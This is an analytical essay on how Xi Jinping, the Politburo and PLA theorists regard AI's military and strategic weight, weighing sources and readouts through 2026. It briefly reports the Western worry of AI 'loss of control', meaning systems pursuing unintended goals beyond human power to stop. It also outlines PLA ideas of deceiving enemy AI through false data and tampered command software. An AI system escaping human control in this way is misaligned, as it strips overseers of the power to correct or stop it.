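# How Chinese leaders and the People's Liberation Army see AI as a military and strategic factor

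## Who speaks for China on AI, and how far their words can be trusted

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a declared priority of the Chinese state since July 2017, when the government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. Theorists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expect AI to bring a new kind of war. How much China's leaders and officers really expect from AI affects how hard they will compete for it and how much danger they see in American efforts to hold them back.

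China has published no strategy for the military use of AI, as Puranen and Kukkola (2025) point out in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*. The available sources are speeches, summaries of closed meetings, textbooks and a great many newspaper articles, which differ widely in how far they commit anyone.

### From Xi Jinping down

Xi Jinping is by far the most authoritative voice. He is general secretary of the Communist Party, president, and chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, which is the Party's army rather than the state's. Under a rule added to the Party's constitution in 2017, Xi makes all major military decisions, according to Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*. The Commission had seven members after that year's reforms. By October 2026, purges had left only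 Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). A text from the Commission is now very nearly a text from Xi, and the Commission no longer has a group of senior generals whose speeches could be compared with his.

The Politburo, made up of the Party's top leaders, ranks just below Xi. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (China Strategic Perspectives, 2013), the veteran China watchers Paul Godwin and Alice Miller set out the wider order of authority. A Politburo member outranks a minister. A statement in the name of the government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks what the ministry's spokesman tells reporters. *People's Daily* is the only newspaper that speaks for the Party's Central Committee, and only in certain formats, chiefly editorials and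 "commentator" articles. An article by a named contributor does not speak for the regime, even in *People's Daily*. Godwin and Miller developed this ranking to interpret threats of force in a crisis, so applying it to AI stretches it somewhat, but asking who had to approve a statement works for any subject.

Military theory also has a hierarchy. Wirth puts the leader's military thought at the top, followed by the Commission's strategy and then the operational concepts that the PLA's research institutes develop, above all the Academy of Military Science. The Academy's collective work carries real weight because the Academy reports to the Commission. In War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), Peter Mattis contrasts two books. Thirty-five Academy researchers produced *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments, whereas two colonels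 wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* as individuals, so analysts will learn little from it about how the PLA has decided to fight. In *Observations on PLA Studies*, Mattis also passes on a rule of thumb from the American research organisation CNA that authoritative books tend to have principal editors and an editorial committee rather than individually named authors. The PLA's National Defence University publishes its own textbook, also titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, which is good evidence of what officers learn but weaker evidence of what commanders plan.

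*PLA Daily* is the Commission's official newspaper and the source that foreign readers most often misread. According to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), it published over 2,600 editorials and theoretical articles in 2025, or about seven a day. Godwin and Miller judge that its editorials and commentator articles express the newspaper's own position, which ranks a step or more below *People's Daily* in authority. A theoretical article under an officer's name is that officer's argument, which an editor found acceptable. The journal *China Military Science* gives officers more room, and its long run makes it useful for tracking how their views change. MITRE's *The Chinese Way of War* (2020) used twenty years of it this way. An article there can show that a view is respectable inside the PLA, but not that it has prevailed.

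Civilian experts at universities and think tanks cannot commit the state, and their standing depends mostly on their access to leaders. A professor whom the Party has asked to lecture to the Politburo deserves more attention than one who interviews well. Company heads understand the technology better than most generals do, but they speak for firms that must please investors and avoid trouble with regulators. Their statements are decent evidence of what the builders of Chinese AI believe but poor evidence of what Beijing has decided.

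### Study sessions and readouts

Much of what outsiders know of Xi's views on AI comes from Politburo study sessions. At these meetings, which last about two hours, the Party's top leaders usually hear an expert lecture, and then Xi speaks. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set up the practice after becoming general secretary in 2002. In 2025, an anonymous writer in the newsletter ChinaTalk described how the lectures are prepared. Party functionaries choose the expert and work on the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. One lecturer spent over three months preparing, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals.

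The sessions go through three dress rehearsals and mostly formalize and publicize a view that Xi Jinping already holds. The scholar Yiyi Lu listed further uses in 2007, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of an earlier readout on AI repeats. The sessions also send signals to lower officials, build agreement among the leaders, help to carry out policy and improve the leaders' image. Action sometimes follows. A session on military governance in July 2023 came shortly before a purge that removed nine generals that December, and a ministry's 2021 guidelines on blockchain quoted from a 2019 session.

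The public gets only a readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua usually issues. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a table of the current Politburo's study sessions, lists the date and subject of 24 sessions up to April 2026. Twenty had a lecturer, who was a professor, a Party official, a ministry researcher or a military officer. The table describes all twenty in almost the same words, with the lecturer explaining the question and making suggestions, and the members listening carefully and holding a discussion. The suggestions and any disagreement stay secret. The table also skips from the twelfth session to the fourteenth without explanation, so even the list of subjects may be incomplete.

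Official reports give no more detail on military matters. On 30 July 2026 Sun Zheng, from the Commission's strategic planning office, lectured the Politburo on military modernization. Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026) devoted one sentence to the lecture and several paragraphs to Xi's remarks, which were mostly about Party control, corruption, combat readiness and cooperation with civilian authorities. AI came up in one sentence, about using unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually building an "intelligentized" military system.

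Readers who rely on English miss even more. Official media often publish less detail in English, as DigiChina's editors noted in 2018, and the meaning can change in translation. Xi described AI as an "international" public good, but Xinhua's English service changed the word to "global", as ChinaTalk pointed out. An international good can benefit some countries and not others, so the English version suggests a broader promise than Xi made.

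### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

The word "intelligentized" comes from the PLA's own account of history, which divides war into stages by their dominant technology. In mechanized war, tanks, ships and aircraft fight their counterparts. In informatized war, the stage that current Chinese strategy assumes, sensors, networks and precision weapons decide the outcome, and the aim is to paralyse the enemy's system by striking its critical points. In intelligentized war, AI runs through sensing, command, weapons and support. The stages overlap, and Xi has called for the PLA to develop all three together. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as only on the horizon. Puranen and Kukkola stress that the prevailing "form of warfare" is an official concept, which the Party and PLA leadership define and military strategy starts from. It also draws on the Marxist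 idea that material forces drive war from one form to the next. An officer who writes that intelligentized war is coming is therefore partly forecasting and partly stating doctrine.

### Three claims about AI and power

"China thinks AI is decisive" can mean at least three different things. The quotations below are invented to show what someone who believed each one would say.

- **The weak claim** is that AI is one of the main sources of national power. "A country that falls behind in AI will end up poorer and weaker, like a country that was late to electricity."
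- **The middle claim** is that AI changes how wars are won, so that the side that uses it better has a large advantage. "Give two equal armies the same weapons, and the one with better AI will find the other first and beat it."
- **The strong claim** is that the first country to build very advanced AI gains superiority that others cannot undo. "Whoever first builds a machine that out-thinks people will be ahead for good."

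Evidence for the weak claim appears throughout Chinese official writing, but it should not count as evidence for the other two. A government can invest heavily in AI because it wants productive factories and better hospitals, while doubting that algorithms will decide a battle over Taiwan. Xi's description of AI as a "strategic technology" in 2018 is consistent with the weak claim but doesn't settle the other two.

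The step from the middle claim to the strong one is even larger. Armies have often gained a large advantage from a new technology and then lost it as rivals copied or countered it. To believe the strong claim, a leader has to believe something more about AI, perhaps that very advanced systems would speed up the building of even better ones, so that the gap widens faster than anyone can close it, or that the leading country could use its advantage to stop the others before they caught up. A general can be certain that AI will transform targeting and command without having considered either idea.

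These beliefs also imply different policies. Someone who holds the weak claim will want AI spread through the whole economy. The middle claim implies a need for military data, training and procurement. If Xi held the strong claim, it would make sense to put scarce chips and the best researchers into the race to be first, even if everything else suffered badly. This makes it possible, at least in principle, to check what Chinese leaders say against what they do.

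### How published texts mislead

Loyalty is the most obvious distortion. Wirth reports that political indoctrination takes up between 20 and 40 per cent of the working hours of Party members and PLA personnel, depending on their position. After Xi gathered more than 420 senior PLA officials for a political conference in 2014, generals published pledges of loyalty full of lavish praise. In such an army, once the chairman has used a word, everybody uses it. A hundred articles on intelligentized war may amount to one opinion and ninety-nine echoes. It is suggestive that when Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 for CNA, they found that most of the writers never explicitly defined intelligent warfare. (The concept was new, so vagueness alone doesn't prove that the writers were reciting.)

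Loyalty can also produce scepticism about AI. Many of the writers in that survey insisted that people will remain the decisive factor in war, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought Marxist and Maoist teaching had influenced them. An officer who plays down AI may have studied its weaknesses or may just be repeating Maoist doctrine.

Money probably influences what Chinese researchers write, too. An institute that works on drone swarms has a financial reason to predict that they will be widely used and to warn that the Americans are ahead. Outsiders can rarely prove this motive in a given article, but it is common among researchers elsewhere, and it would be surprising if Chinese researchers did not share it.

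Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese scholars treat the United States as the front-runner in intelligentized war, and that Chinese ideas about AI in command closely resemble an American project to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. Chinese visions of small, constantly recombining units also resemble the American concept of "mosaic warfare". So a striking passage about the future of war may only describe Pentagon thinking, and an American analyst who cites it as proof of Chinese ambition may be mistaking American ideas for the PLA's own intentions.

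Some Chinese texts are written for foreign readers. A witness in FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011) described how propaganda officials coordinate with the Chinese policy experts who often speak to foreign media, and advised asking what the authorities want whenever they say different things at home and abroad. Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* describes how 2025 commentaries under that pen name quoted American critics of US tariffs, partly to sway debate in the United States. China could have reason to boast about its AI to deter an enemy, or to talk of restraint to reassure one.

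All of this concerns what China publishes, and Wirth notes that many key military documents are classified. The PLA's outline for joint operations, for example, took effect in November 2020, and the authorities confirmed that it existed but did not release it. The lack of a published AI strategy may therefore mean that none exists or that it is secret. Officials rarely voice the strong claim, but given this secrecy, their silence is almost no evidence that Beijing does not believe it.

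### What can correct for this

Close reading of Chinese statements sometimes works. Godwin and Miller followed China's statements during the 1978–79 border crisis with Vietnam and found that the warnings became more authoritative and sharper, until a *People's Daily* editorial of 25 December 1978 declared that Hanoi had "gone far enough". The PLA attacked on 17 February 1979. A change in an authoritative formula was far more informative than the many routine denunciations. But Beijing wanted Hanoi to understand those warnings. It has no such reason to make its AI plans clear, so close reading should work less well for AI.

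Comparing texts helps with some of the other distortions. Differences between the Chinese and English versions of a text can reveal a message meant for foreigners, and checking a PLA article against American writing from a few years earlier can show that its ideas were borrowed. Admissions of weakness deserve extra weight, because an author usually gains little by making them, but they still call for some caution. For years PLA writers have complained of the "five incapables", a list of commanders' failings that includes an inability to judge a situation or cope with the unexpected. The complaint may be sincere, but it has also become a slogan.

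The best way to check what Chinese sources say is to compare it with what the state and the PLA do. Wirth reads official and semi-official sources alongside doctrinal debates and the PLA's observable activity at the operational level. For AI, the same method can include budgets, contracts and chip purchases. Spending is harder to fake than enthusiasm, but judging which claim it supports takes the same care. A PLA order for software that picks out targets fits the middle claim but isn't evidence for or against the strong one. If the state took chips from the rest of the economy and gave them to one or two laboratories, that would be hard to explain with the weak claim.

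## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo say about AI

Xi Jinping presents AI as part of a longer history in which technological revolutions raise some nations and ruin others. The Party's set phrase for the present stage is "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation", which is also the title of a glossary entry by the Center for Strategic Translation. The phrase became official in 2013 at one of the first Politburo study sessions that Xi organised.

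In this story, steam power started the first revolution in eighteenth-century Britain. Steel, electricity and industrial chemicals drove the second, and computers and the internet the third. Britain and then the United States led these revolutions, and each became the dominant power of its time. China under the Qing dynasty missed its chance, and Chinese schoolchildren learn the moral as "the backward will be beaten". *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science* (Greer 2024) quotes a 2016 speech in which Xi told scientists that China had "missed technological revolution time and again" and had sunk from a world power to a half-colonised country that others could bully.

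Greer finds three premises behind the story: science and technology matter more to national strength than anything else, they advance in sudden leaps that mostly reward whoever leaps first, and the next leap has just begun. Together, these premises make delay look dangerous. In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021), a May 2018 speech that the Party withheld for almost three years, Xi warned that some historical crossroads recur but others are "fleeting". Xi added that science and technology had never affected the fate of nations so deeply. By June 2024, Xi was describing the technological revolution and the struggle between superpowers as "intertwined", according to The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Leadership Says Country Needs an Innovative Leap Forward in Quantum* (2024).

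Other parts of the state have taken up the theory. Greer discusses a book on the rise and fall of great powers by analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that belongs to China's main intelligence agency. Their chapter on the general laws of rise and fall traces national power to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It has no general discussion of military strategy, and alliances and conquest play no part in its account of how powers rise. The analysts have good reason to agree with Xi, but they did not have to leave out military power to do so.

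In both the theory and the strong claim, the leading country gains great rewards, but the theory also requires that a leading country can be overtaken. The United States overtook Britain, and Xi hopes that China will overtake the United States. China would have lost the contest long ago if the first country to master a decisive technology kept its superiority for good.

### The two study sessions on AI

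The Politburo devoted study sessions to AI on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. The readouts are available in English as DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) and *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table compares the two readouts.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
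|---|---|---|
| **Lecturer** | Gao Wen of Peking University, a member of the committee that advises on the 2017 AI plan | Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| **What AI is** | A "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect, pulling other fields along behind it | A "strategic technology" that is leading the new revolution |
| **What AI changes** | The economy, society and "the structure of international politics and economics" | How people produce and live |
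| **Aims** | The initiative in global technological competition; a place in the front rank of AI theory | An early lead and an advantage in AI; the initiative in developing and governing it |
| **Chips and software** | Not named; "critical and core technologies" should be in Chinese hands | High-end chips and foundational software, in a system that China itself controls |
| **Risks** | "Potential risks" to study and prevent; AI must be secure, reliable and controllable | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
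| **Other countries** | Rivals in a competition | Partners, above all in the Global South; AI as an "international public good" |
| **Armed forces** | No mention | No mention |

Much of the wording barely changed in six and a half years, although the technology changed enormously. Helen Toner of CSET made this point in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of short comments by specialists. The 2025 readout doesn't mention large language models, generative AI, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, although the readout of an ordinary Politburo meeting in April 2023 did include a phrase that translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". Zheng made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, an older branch of the field, so the choice of lecturer doesn't suggest that the Politburo wanted to hear about the newest models.

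The clearest change is that the readout specifically mentions chips and software, after two and a half years of American chip controls. It also says that China still has shortcomings in basic theory and in key core technologies. That sentence is missing from CSET's translation but appears in the Chinese text and translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. Xi was telling the Politburo that China's AI had leapt forward but still depended on technology that China could not make well enough.

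Specialists interpreted the readout differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw the passage on chips as a direct response to what the leadership "likely sees as an existential threat", falling behind in AI while the United States races for a decisive advantage. Triolo's summary was "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing thinks it can win the competition by getting AI into use across the economy. Loke's reading is closer to the text. The headline calls for AI work that is "strongly oriented toward applications", and two paragraphs cover data, industry, finance and education, while one covers basic research and chips. Triolo may still be right about the fear behind the text, since a readout is unlikely to reveal it.

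In the CSET translation, Xi urges China to "win superiority" in AI, which could be misread as a call for a permanent lead. Sinocism translates the same phrase as "gain the advantage". The Chinese noun, *youshi*, is an everyday word for being better placed than someone else, and it does not imply that the lead would be permanent. Xi uses the same word in the readout for the "advantages" of China's system for mobilising national resources.

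In the 2018 readout, Xi spoke of AI's effect on international politics and of a global competition. The 2025 readout dropped those phrases, although the rivalry had become far worse, and its last paragraph offered help to poorer countries. The two readouts therefore don't show Xi's language about power growing steadily tougher. Officials may simply have come to expect more foreign readers.

### Orders to the armed forces

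The PLA was not mentioned in either AI session, but Xi gives orders on military AI elsewhere. The most authoritative are in the reports that the general secretary delivers to the Party congress every five years.

In his 2017 report to the Party Congress, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces in English, Xi told the armed forces to "speed up development of intelligent military" and to remember that technology is "the core combat capability". He did not explain what an intelligent military would be. His 2022 report was more definite. In the official translation, which appears in NPC Observer's *20th Party Congress Report* (2023), he told the PLA to study "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it, and to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The same translation gives intelligentization as "the application of smart technologies",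 which a reader who did not know the Chinese term could easily miss. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* contrasts the 2022 report with the 2019 defence white paper, which had only recognised that intelligentized war was on the horizon.

It was one of many instructions in the military section of the 2022 report, which also covers strategic deterrence, joint command, logistics, training, military law, officers' education and veterans' services. The section opens with the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and soon turns to political loyalty. Xi does not argue anywhere in it that the side with better AI will win.

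The Chinese readout from Xinhua of the 30 July 2026 study session on military modernization puts loyalty and corruption ahead of AI. The paragraph on loyalty and corruption comes first and is about 140 characters long. The only sentence on AI, which calls for building an intelligentized military system "gradually", has 36 characters, and testing, training and readiness for war get 42. In the loyalty paragraph, Xi calls political work the foundation of the army, demands a deeper "rectification" of soldiers' thinking, and wants the gun to obey the Party forever. This emphasis is unsurprising after purges that nearly emptied the Central Military Commission.

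Xinhua's English account of the session, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), gave foreign readers a different impression. It puts combat capability and intelligent technology ahead of the Party's control, mentions corruption only in the last sentence, and omits the rectification of soldiers' thinking.

The word "gradually" in the 2026 sentence is weak evidence that Xi now expects less from AI, even though both congress reports had said "speed up". The 2022 order to speed up concerned particular capabilities, whereas the 2026 sentence concerns an entire military system. The 2017 order did apply to the military as a whole, so the tone has become less hurried since then. All these texts show that Xi has wanted the PLA to adopt AI since at least 2017. That is consistent with the middle claim, but a leader who thought AI merely useful, and did not want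 to risk being without it, could have given the same orders.

### What Xi told scientists and foreigners in 2026

Xi spoke about advanced technology to three audiences in the first seven months of 2026. The first was the Politburo, at a study session on "future industries" on 30 January. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave the lecture. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), the current Politburo has given about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023.

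The January session is unusually helpful because the Party later published the whole speech in *Qiushi*, its leading theoretical journal, so readers can compare it with the readout. In Xinhua's readout, Xi wants to "intensify efforts" on core technologies. In the speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi 2026), he calls for "extraordinary measures" to break the chokepoints that hold China back. He also places China in the world's first tier for future industries as a whole, concedes that it has many weaknesses, and tells local governments to stop following fashions and wasting money. The readout omits all three points. A readout can therefore be milder than the speech it summarises, in both urgency and criticism, and the same may be true of the two AI sessions, for which only readouts are public.

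On 8 July Xi addressed the country's leading scientists and engineers in Beijing. *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, published by the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, contains a nearly complete text of the speech. Xi told them that scientific and technological strength is "increasingly becoming the core competitiveness of nations". He then turned to AI, saying that it is flourishing, relies on data, computing power and algorithms, and is spreading into every other field. The situation, he said, both inspires China and puts pressure on it, and the country must become a leading power in science and technology by 2035. This is probably the best single passage for the view that Xi treats AI as a foundation of national power, because he moves directly from national strength to AI to the need for haste while addressing the people who have to do the work.

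Xi also acknowledged obstacles, including too little original research, a poorly balanced pool of talent and wasted money. China's spending on research and development reached 2.8 per cent of national output in 2025, exceeding the average for the OECD group of mostly rich countries for the first time. But some of the money went to duplicate projects and some contributed to corruption. Xinhua's English account, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), keeps the complaints about waste but omits the line about the competitiveness of nations and the passage on the rise of AI.

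Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had attended in person, as Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. His speech, published in full as Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, places AI after steam, electricity and the internet, each of which made possible "a giant leap in economic and social development". This version of the theory of history no longer includes nations that fall behind or are beaten. Xi called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and said it should be a symphony rather than "a solo performance by a single country". He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI, and celebrated the founding in Shanghai of a World AI Cooperation Organization.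 One sentence, plainly meant for Washington, opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

Xi can believe in both competition and cooperation, and selling Chinese AI to the developing world serves both. Where the two speeches differ, the Beijing speech is the better guide to priorities because officials and scientists have to act on it, whereas the Shanghai speech was partly an advertisement. Both speeches compare AI with the great technologies of the past. This comparison is almost exactly the weak claim, since steam and electricity made the countries that mastered them rich and strong, and neither remained exclusive to the country that had it first.

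### The dispute over "loss of control"

Near the end of the Shanghai speech, Xi called on governments to keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, said this was Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She was commenting in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, where several specialists disagreed about how much significance to give the speech.

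In Western debates about AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that a very capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Arcesati thinks Xi probably did mean AI systems going wrong. He distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean flaws in the models themselves versus harm from how people use them. But she doubts that the leadership fully shares the Western worry. The word "controllable" has been common in Chinese AI policy for years, and it can refer to the Party's political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for Chinese technology. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

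Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, in her view, Beijing wants to be taken seriously as a leader, which means engaging with other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, although Xi had also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI.

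In the Chinese text of his January speech, published in *Qiushi*, Xi told the Politburo to prepare for "new types of risk" and named three: technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and the abuse of data. The readout had reduced all three to "related risks". Xi was therefore talking about technology getting out of control in a closed meeting almost six months before the Shanghai conference, which suggests that the phrase was not meant only for foreigners. But the January session was about a range of technologies, including nuclear fusion and biomanufacturing, so the phrase there covers many kinds of accident, and rogue AI is at most one of them.

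The other evidence from 2026 also suggests that Xi is increasingly concerned about AI's dangers, though he leaves them vague. On 8 July he told the scientists that AI and other frontier technologies were a "double-edged sword" and that this was becoming more obvious. In Shanghai he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and insisted that AI must always remain under human control. These remarks go further than the 2018 readout, which mentioned "potential risks", and further than 2025, when the risks were described as "unprecedented" but not named. They are still far from showing that Xi expects machines that could outwit their makers. A leader could worry about control because he thought AI would become overwhelmingly powerful, or because millions of unreliable AI agents were about to enter banks, power grids and government offices.

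### Whether Xi treats AI as special

Greer raises a serious problem with basing a case about AI on Xi's speeches. The theory of technological revolutions is older than ChatGPT and was never mainly about AI. Greer wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders list AI alongside materials science, genetics, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace, and that in Xi's rhetoric "none of these are privileged over the others".

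Xi has described AI and future industries in similar terms. In 2018 he wanted China to hold "the high ground" in the core technologies of AI and to gain "the initiative" in global competition. In January 2026 he wanted it to seize "the commanding heights" and grasp "the initiative" in future industries. The priorities were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", which is AI in robots and other machines. He called AI "strategic" in both AI sessions and also used the word for future industries. In April 2025 he called for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and in the January speech he called for the same system for all the new industries together.

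Other Politburo members use the same vocabulary. In July 2026 Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo's top body, the Standing Committee, told the China Association for Science and Technology that the country had "seized the commanding heights" in space technology, biotechnology and supercomputing. He listed AI separately, with quantum technology and the life sciences, as a field with continuing breakthroughs. Study sessions don't prove that leaders give AI special status either. The Politburo held one on quantum technology in 2020 and one on blockchain in 2019, though few people now think blockchain determines how countries rank.

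The Party uses phrases like "commanding heights" and "the initiative", which foreign commentators often quote, about any technology it wants. They are therefore almost worthless as evidence that Xi thinks AI matters more than other technologies.

But Greer's conclusion is a little too strong, particularly for what Xi has said since 2024. The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, and Xi has given a keynote speech on it in person. His speech of 8 July 2026 only lists quantum technology and the life sciences, but it describes AI separately, directly after the sentence on the competitiveness of nations. Xi also gives AI a different role from the other technologies. In 2018 he compared it to a "lead goose", which flies at the front of the formation and makes the flight easier for the birds behind. In April 2025 he wanted AI to change the way scientists do research and to speed up breakthroughs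 "in every field", which would include fusion, gene editing and quantum computing. He does not say in any of these speeches that those technologies should do the same for AI.

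## The PLA theory that AI changes how wars are won

Xi has ordered the PLA to adopt AI, but his orders don't include an explanation of how it would help the PLA win. PLA theorists try to provide one. They argue that a modern battle produces far more information than people can absorb, that machines can absorb it, and that the army that understands the battle first can strike while its enemy is still working out what is happening.

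Many PLA writers use an idea from the American fighter pilot John Boyd, who described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, and act. A side that goes through this "OODA loop" faster keeps changing the situation before the other side can respond. In the PLA's version, informatized war made information travel faster, and AI will speed up the whole loop, including the decisions.

The theory is now part of officers' education. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes how the 2020 edition of the National Defence University's textbook made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict. The PLA also links AI to its largest ambition, matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026).

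### Kania's reports and the CNA survey

Many Western readers first learned of these ideas from Elsa Kania, an American analyst who published several studies of the subject between 2017 and 2021. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) draws on Chinese media reports, government plans, and academic and technical articles. Its title refers to a prediction by some PLA thinkers that combat will become too fast for human minds to follow. Kania concluded that the PLA expected AI to change the character of war and to become critical to military power. The PLA had learned much from American projects, but Kania expected it to take a different path, partly because it might be more willing to remove people from decisions.

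Kania warns in a footnote that "the PLA" does not have a single view, that it had no formal AI strategy, and that technical officers and commanders probably disagreed. Kania explains in another footnote that "AI" in the report means narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, and not general AI. The report is therefore good evidence that PLA writers held the middle claim, but it was not meant as evidence about the strong claim.

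Kania (2020) later found, in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, that the weapons China called "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on its industry's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

The CNA survey of 52 articles is more systematic. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) searched for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in articles published from 18 October 2017 to 1 December 2020, and coded each article by theme. The start date is the day Xi told the Party congress to speed up intelligentization. *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of the articles, and the rest came from five other official newspapers. More than a quarter had authors from the Academy of Military Science.

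The writers largely agreed that AI would make operations faster and reduce the number of people on the battlefield. They disagreed about how much machines should decide and whether AI would make war more likely. Some thought cheap robots would tempt governments to fight, while others thought intelligentized war would be so destructive that states would restrain it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA did not yet have an official understanding of intelligent warfare.

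Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge that newspapers have little space for technical detail, so the survey is a better guide to what officers imagined than to what engineers were building. The sample is also small. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 967 *PLA Daily* articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in 2018 alone, and 2,513 in 2025.

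### From sensors to swarms

Writers in the CNA survey call **data** the "new oil" and the foundation of intelligent warfare. An army with more complete data should see more of the battlefield and train better algorithms, and one writer claims that the probability of victory rises with the completeness of the data, the power of the computers and the quality of the algorithms. In the autumn of 2019 the Academy of Military Science ran a weekly series on military data in *PLA Daily*, which called for common formats, open standards and centralised databases. These practical proposals suggest that the academy wants the technology to work. Lim found about 340 articles in *PLA Daily* that connect AI with the quality or management of data, with the annual count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets.

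**Fusion** means that machines combine data from many sensors into one picture. A faint radar return, a burst of radio traffic and an hour-old satellite photograph may each mean little, but together they could reveal a missile launcher on the move. In this theory, the side with better algorithms can see through the "fog of the battlefield" and predict what will happen next.

Chinese researchers also worry about what American fusion could do to China. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a *New York Times* review of over 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. Because the researchers are admitting a weakness, their studies are among the better signs that Chinese specialists believe this part of the theory.

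**AI-aided command** is supposed to turn a picture of the battlefield into orders. Software drafts several plans, estimates how each would turn out and recommends one. Some writers expect this to cut decision time from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

Most writers nevertheless want people to make the strategic decisions and machines to have more freedom in tactics. Human-machine teaming appears in 34 of the 52 articles in the CNA survey. A minority of writers expects machines to take over. One cites the 2016 match in which Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and predicts that neural networks will eventually take people "out of the loop".

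*PLA Daily* has continued to support human command as its coverage of AI has grown. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026, for phrases that give a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it. The number of articles about AI containing such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim cautions that the articles show what the institution has publicly committed itself to, but not what officers privately think.

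AI cannot provide the full speed advantage described in the theory if a commander has to approve every strike. Each decision would still take as long as the commander does, so a machine that finishes its part in a millisecond would save little time.

**Unmanned weapons** would carry out the orders. The writers discuss swarms more than any other kind of unmanned operation. Thousands of cheap drones could scout, jam, deceive and attack together, and exhaust an expensive air defence by giving it more targets than it has missiles. Kania thought the PLA might use swarms this way against American aircraft carriers. Some writers also imagine machines that hide for long periods near a target or shipping lane, for example in the deep sea, and attack on command.

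The claimed advantages of uncrewed systems are low cost, surprise and a willingness to take risks that no one would take with a crew on board. These advantages make striking first more attractive. One writer calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how such a strike might escalate a war, which is alarming because the literature is about how to fight a nuclear power.

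Some writers prefer small units to swarms of thousands, arguing that AI will make each weapon so effective that small units can do what large ones did before. Both approaches could be right for different missions, but they would lead the PLA to buy different equipment.

The theory includes **attacks on the enemy's judgment**, which Chinese writers call cognitive warfare. An army that relies on AI can be deceived through its data. An attacker might insert false images, tamper with command software or block sensors so that the enemy makes quick but wrong decisions. The aim is to make the other side lose its confidence or its will, and so achieve Sun Tzu's ideal of winning without fighting.

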